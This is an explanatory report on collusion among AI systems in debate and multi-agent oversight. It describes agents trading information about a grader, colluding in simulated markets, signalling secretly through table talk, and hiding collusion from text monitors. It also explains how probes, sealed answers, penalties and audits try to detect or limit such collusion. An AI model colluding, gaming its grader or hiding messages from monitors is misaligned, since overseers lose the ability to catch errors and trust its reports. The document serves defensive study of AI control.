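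Debaters could also cooperate during training, when developers may run thousands of debates at once. The two debaters in each debate compete with each other, but neither loses anything by telling debaters elsewhere which arguments sway the judge. The ExploitGym agents traded this kind of information about their grader. If debaters found a similar channel, they could all become better at manipulating the judge while still competing in their own debates.

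## How can an exchange be set up and watched to limit these risks?

An overseer could stop AI systems from conspiring by never letting them communicate, but then they couldn't point out each other's mistakes. More contact helps them find errors but also gives them more chances to influence one another. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94–99% of initially divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when the models reconsidered without debating. Groups that went from a two-to-one split to unanimity settled on the initial majority's answer 73–83% of the time. Following the initial majority was also the most common way for groups to reach a unanimous wrong answer.

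*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often models in the minority switched to the majority's answer, using copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B. In ordinary debates on competition mathematics, they switched 74% of the time when the majority was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. Suppose 100 groups of three start out split two to one, the majority is right in 75 of them, and models in the majority never change their answers. At these rates, about 68 groups would become unanimous, and 19% of those would be wrong.

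The same study tested a method that regulates the relationships between debaters as the group's state changes. It moved the two rates to 83% and 18%. At those rates, about 66 groups would become unanimous, but only 7% of them would be wrong. The models influence each other about as much as before, but more often toward the correct answer.

### Choosing the systems and their memory

Pairing different systems is meant to reduce shared errors and collusion. The evidence on collusion is mixed. Cahyono cites research by Aharon and colleagues in which models from the same family more often made the same choice without communicating. But when Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a model from another company and kept the reward in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

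Pairing models of different sizes doesn't do much to prevent collusion either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion in a simulated market. They took 458 rounds to settle into collusion, compared with 195 for two copies of the larger model, but the price was nearly the same. The smaller model learned to follow the larger one's lead. Both came from the same family, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairing models that were trained differently.

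Choosing systems from different companies also gives the overseer less control over the exchange. Reid and colleagues distinguish between an organization that governs every agent and organizations that share an environment under agreed rules. Only the first can change the whole system alone. An overseer may be unable to erase another company's records or examine its model's internal activity. The overseer should also measure how often the chosen systems make the same mistakes, since systems from different companies don't necessarily err independently.

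Starting each exchange with fresh copies prevents the systems from carrying over collusive habits. Erasing only part of their memory often isn't enough. Even after a full erasure, when Cahyono kept the reward in place, all 15 pairs of DeepSeek agents were colluding again within five episodes. Erasing memory also makes long projects harder, so it suits separate questions better than months of joint work.

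### Committing to an answer before talking

If each system locks in its first answer before seeing the others', the overseer can later see which systems changed another's answer. The instructions in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) show one way to do this. Each model is told that no other answers are available, then chooses an option and gives its reasons, normally in 100–200 words. The instructions also tell models to treat quoted contributions as material to discuss, not as orders.

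Sealed answers may also make the systems less likely to give in, since most of the models Ni and Zou tested gave in less often when they could see their own earlier answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) lists other remedies that researchers have studied, including hiding the participants' identities. However, sealing prevents the systems from clearing up a simple misunderstanding before they commit to an answer, and it can't remove an error that both learned in training.

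After the sealed answers, the overseer can keep contact short, since one critique helped AI judges about as much as a full debate did.

### Requiring plain language

Requiring plain language may make the systems less capable. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that agents exchanging internal states explored more options and succeeded more often. Liu adds that words can lose meaning when the sender and receiver have different background knowledge or use different terms. This loss probably affects systems trained on different data more than copies of one model.

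In a debate, the loss in capability from requiring plain language is usually worth accepting because the judge needs to understand the arguments. But readable messages can still contain a hidden code, so the overseer also needs the evidence behind them, such as the program a critic ran and its output.

### Rewards, penalties and direct checks

Besides giving debaters opposing rewards, an overseer can punish collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated markets where two AI-run firms could collude by dividing the goods between them. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Banning collusion in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When software checked the public market results for evidence of collusion and applied penalties that the agents knew about in advance, severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

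Penalties had less effect in Cahyono's experiments. Agents lost 10 points each time they accepted work without seeing the complete record of how it was done. Pairs of agents running on the three models still colluded in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes. When a message also named the violation, the rates were 19%, 82% and 86%. Cahyono's agents were already colluding when the penalties began, so penalties may be better at preventing collusion than at ending it. The tasks were also very different, so the two results are hard to compare.

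Warning agents that their thoughts will be monitored can increase collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a significant increase among agents that had no explicit instruction to collude.

Letting Cahyono's agents see the complete records worked much better. Agents that had been colluding then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, without anyone having to detect the collusion first.

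Direct checks take time, and a person has to know what to check. A few checks can also mislead, as the experiment with invented countries showed.

### What cartel enforcement can and cannot teach

In January 2026, Idowu and colleagues sorted the methods people use against human collusion into five groups and proposed a version of each for AI, but they did not test these proposals.

| Human practice | Version for AI systems | Where the analogy breaks |
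|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lower rewards, fewer tools or exclusion | A developer can release a slightly changed copy with a clean record |
| Leniency for those who report | Rewards for revealing collusion | A system may have no internal representation of the fact that it is colluding |
| Monitoring | Complete logs and random audits | Similar training can make systems act alike without any coordination |
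| Market design | Sealed answers, limited messages and changing participants | The same limits can block useful cooperation |
| Governance | Separate teams to run and monitor the systems, with regular rotation | Systems can adapt faster than people revise the rules |

A fine deters a company because the company expects to exist next year and remember the fine. Penalizing one copy of a model doesn't change how the other copies behave unless the developer uses the penalty in training. Retraining is more powerful than any fine because it can change every future copy. But Idowu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade the detector instead of learning not to collude. It is also hard to know what to retrain, because investigators often can't trace collusion to a particular agent or part of its training.

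Leniency works by making conspirators race to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Copying could undermine this. Suppose two AI systems each get 0.3 points if both stay silent. If one reports first, it gets 2 points and the other loses 2. If both report at once, the overseer picks the winner at random, so each averages 0.

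For two unrelated systems, reporting collusion always earns more than staying silent. A system that reports gets 2 instead of 0.3 if its partner stays silent, and 0 instead of −2 if its partner reports. But two copies that always decide alike would each get 0 by reporting and 0.3 by staying silent, so they stay silent. The overseer could reward both copies when they report together, but then they might collude just to report it and collect the reward, a problem Idowu and colleagues also foresee. Systems may also file false reports to get the reward, so someone has to verify each report.

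Sealed bidding is easier to apply to AI debate. In a sealed auction, a cartel member can undercut its partners before they can respond. Likewise, if two AI critics submit their objections at the same time, neither can wait to see whether the other stays silent.

### Looking for collusion inside the models

Models' internal activity might show signs of collusion even when the transcript doesn't. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. They ran committee discussions among four agents and, in half of the runs, secretly told some of them to steer the vote. The probe learned which pattern of internal activity best separated these colluders from honest agents, then scored each agent on how closely its activity matched that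 pattern.

The researchers combined the scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score, which works well if a single agent stands out. Another compares the average of the two highest scores with the average of the rest. If four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and −0.2, the difference is 2.0, which suggests that the first two form a separate group. No method was best in every case, because collusion sometimes produces one strong signal and sometimes several weak ones.

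The researchers then tried the probes on blackjack games in which one agent counted cards and secretly signaled to a partner through ordinary table talk. For each of four models, the best method scored a colluding game higher than an honest one in 99–100% of comparisons. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game as collusion when asked to look for suspicious behavior in the conversation.

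The probes did worse in other new situations, such as sabotaged code reviews. At a threshold where 1% of honest runs would raise an alarm, the best method for one model, Llama 3.1 70B, caught only 38% of the colluding runs. Rose and colleagues also tested agents that had begun to collude without being told to, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing.

Probes also limit the overseer's choice of systems, because they require access to a model's internal activity. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for models with published weights. An overseer who pairs closed models from two rival companies would usually be unable to use probes.

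### Three pitfalls in testing probes

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) showed that tests like these can make probes look better than they are. The study used the same committee scenarios with three to eight agents, and added agents that received the secret instruction but refused to follow it.

The first pitfall is testing a collusion detector after the vote, when it can succeed just by reading the result. A rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from honest discussions 99% of the time, but it detected nothing before the vote. An overseer needs to detect collusion before the vote to prevent a bad decision.

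Probes may also detect the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so. When Mohsin and Rahman compared colluders with agents that had refused to collude, the probe method of Rose and colleagues ranked the colluder higher only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's own best probe did so 100% of the time, but this fell to 61% when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. An overseer could still use such a probe to detect that an outsider had secretly given an agent an instruction, but not to determine whether the agent followed it.

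The third pitfall concerns comparisons with monitors that read only the transcript. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the secret goal before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from agents' public positions, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1% on honest discussions. Their best probe caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate, partly because it could detect the instruction. Text monitors do poorly in such tests largely because the transcript contains so little evidence. A debate transcript would also contain little evidence if two systems colluded by not mentioning a flaw.

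Probes seem to detect something besides instructions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt and let them choose whether to collude, then trained a probe to distinguish those who colluded from those who refused. With the instruction removed, the probe still ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 45% of attempts to collude. If 100 of 100,000 exchanges were collusive, the probe would catch 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so more than 95% of its alarms would be false.

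It is unclear how well probes detect collusion that nobody requested. On published records of such collusion, the best probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-based classifier succeeded 89% of the time because the agents had discussed their plan openly. Rose and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found openly collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, but they looked at the agents' reflections and stated reasons for their verdicts, not their messages to each other. For now, an alarm from a probe is a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the agents are honest.

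### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a trial shows that a new drug reduces readmissions. It asks two AI systems, A, trained mainly on medical papers, and B, trained mainly on trial registrations and statistical reviews. The hospital starts a fresh copy of each and gives both the same paper. It also makes one pharmacist responsible for the result, because having a named safety lead helped teams of agents.

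Each system submits a sealed answer. A says yes, because 40 of 400 patients on the new drug returned to the hospital, compared with 60 of 400 on the old one. B says no. The hospital then reveals both answers, and each system writes one short critique without seeing the other's. B objects that the researchers counted readmissions within 30 days, although they had planned to count them within 90. In its critique of B's answer, A argues that 30 days is a common standard and that the difference is large.

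Next, each system separately names the claim that, if false, would change its answer. Both name their claim about which period the researchers registered before the trial. The pharmacist looks up the registration and finds that it was 90 days. A supplementary table in the paper lists 84 readmissions within 90 days with the new drug and 88 with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital concludes that the trial does not support the claim that the new drug reduces readmissions.

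If the two systems had named different cruxes, or the registration had been missing, the hospital would have recorded the question as unresolved. It would have kept using the old drug and asked a statistician, without giving the systems more turns to persuade the pharmacist. A system could exploit this rule if an unresolved debate earns each side half the reward, because a system that is likely to lose could then get more reward by choosing a crux that nobody can check. The hospital should track how often each system's disputes end unresolved.

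| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Systems with different data | Weak: different model families share somewhat fewer errors, but few experiments change only the data |
| Fresh copies | Good in one setting: full erasure ended collusion once the reward had stopped |
| Sealed first answers | Partial: three of four models gave in less when they could see their earlier answer |
| One critique each | Good for some AI judges on puzzles and programming |
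| Named crux | Indirect: Jiang and colleagues' models looked for the crux, but their overall scores do not show how much this step helped |
| Human check | Partial: complete evidence stopped AI colluders, but a few look-ups misled an AI judge |
| Rule for unresolved cases | Partial: people's confident verdicts after a debate were right more often than the rest |

These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show how well the steps work together.

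The procedure also can't catch an error when both sealed answers are the same and wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions and two systems that were each right 90% of the time, the systems would agree on 910 answers, 55 of them wrong. The random audits that Idowu and colleagues recommend would help the hospital detect these shared mistakes. A pharmacist who checks 46 of the agreed answers at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one error, but finding all 55 could mean checking all 910.
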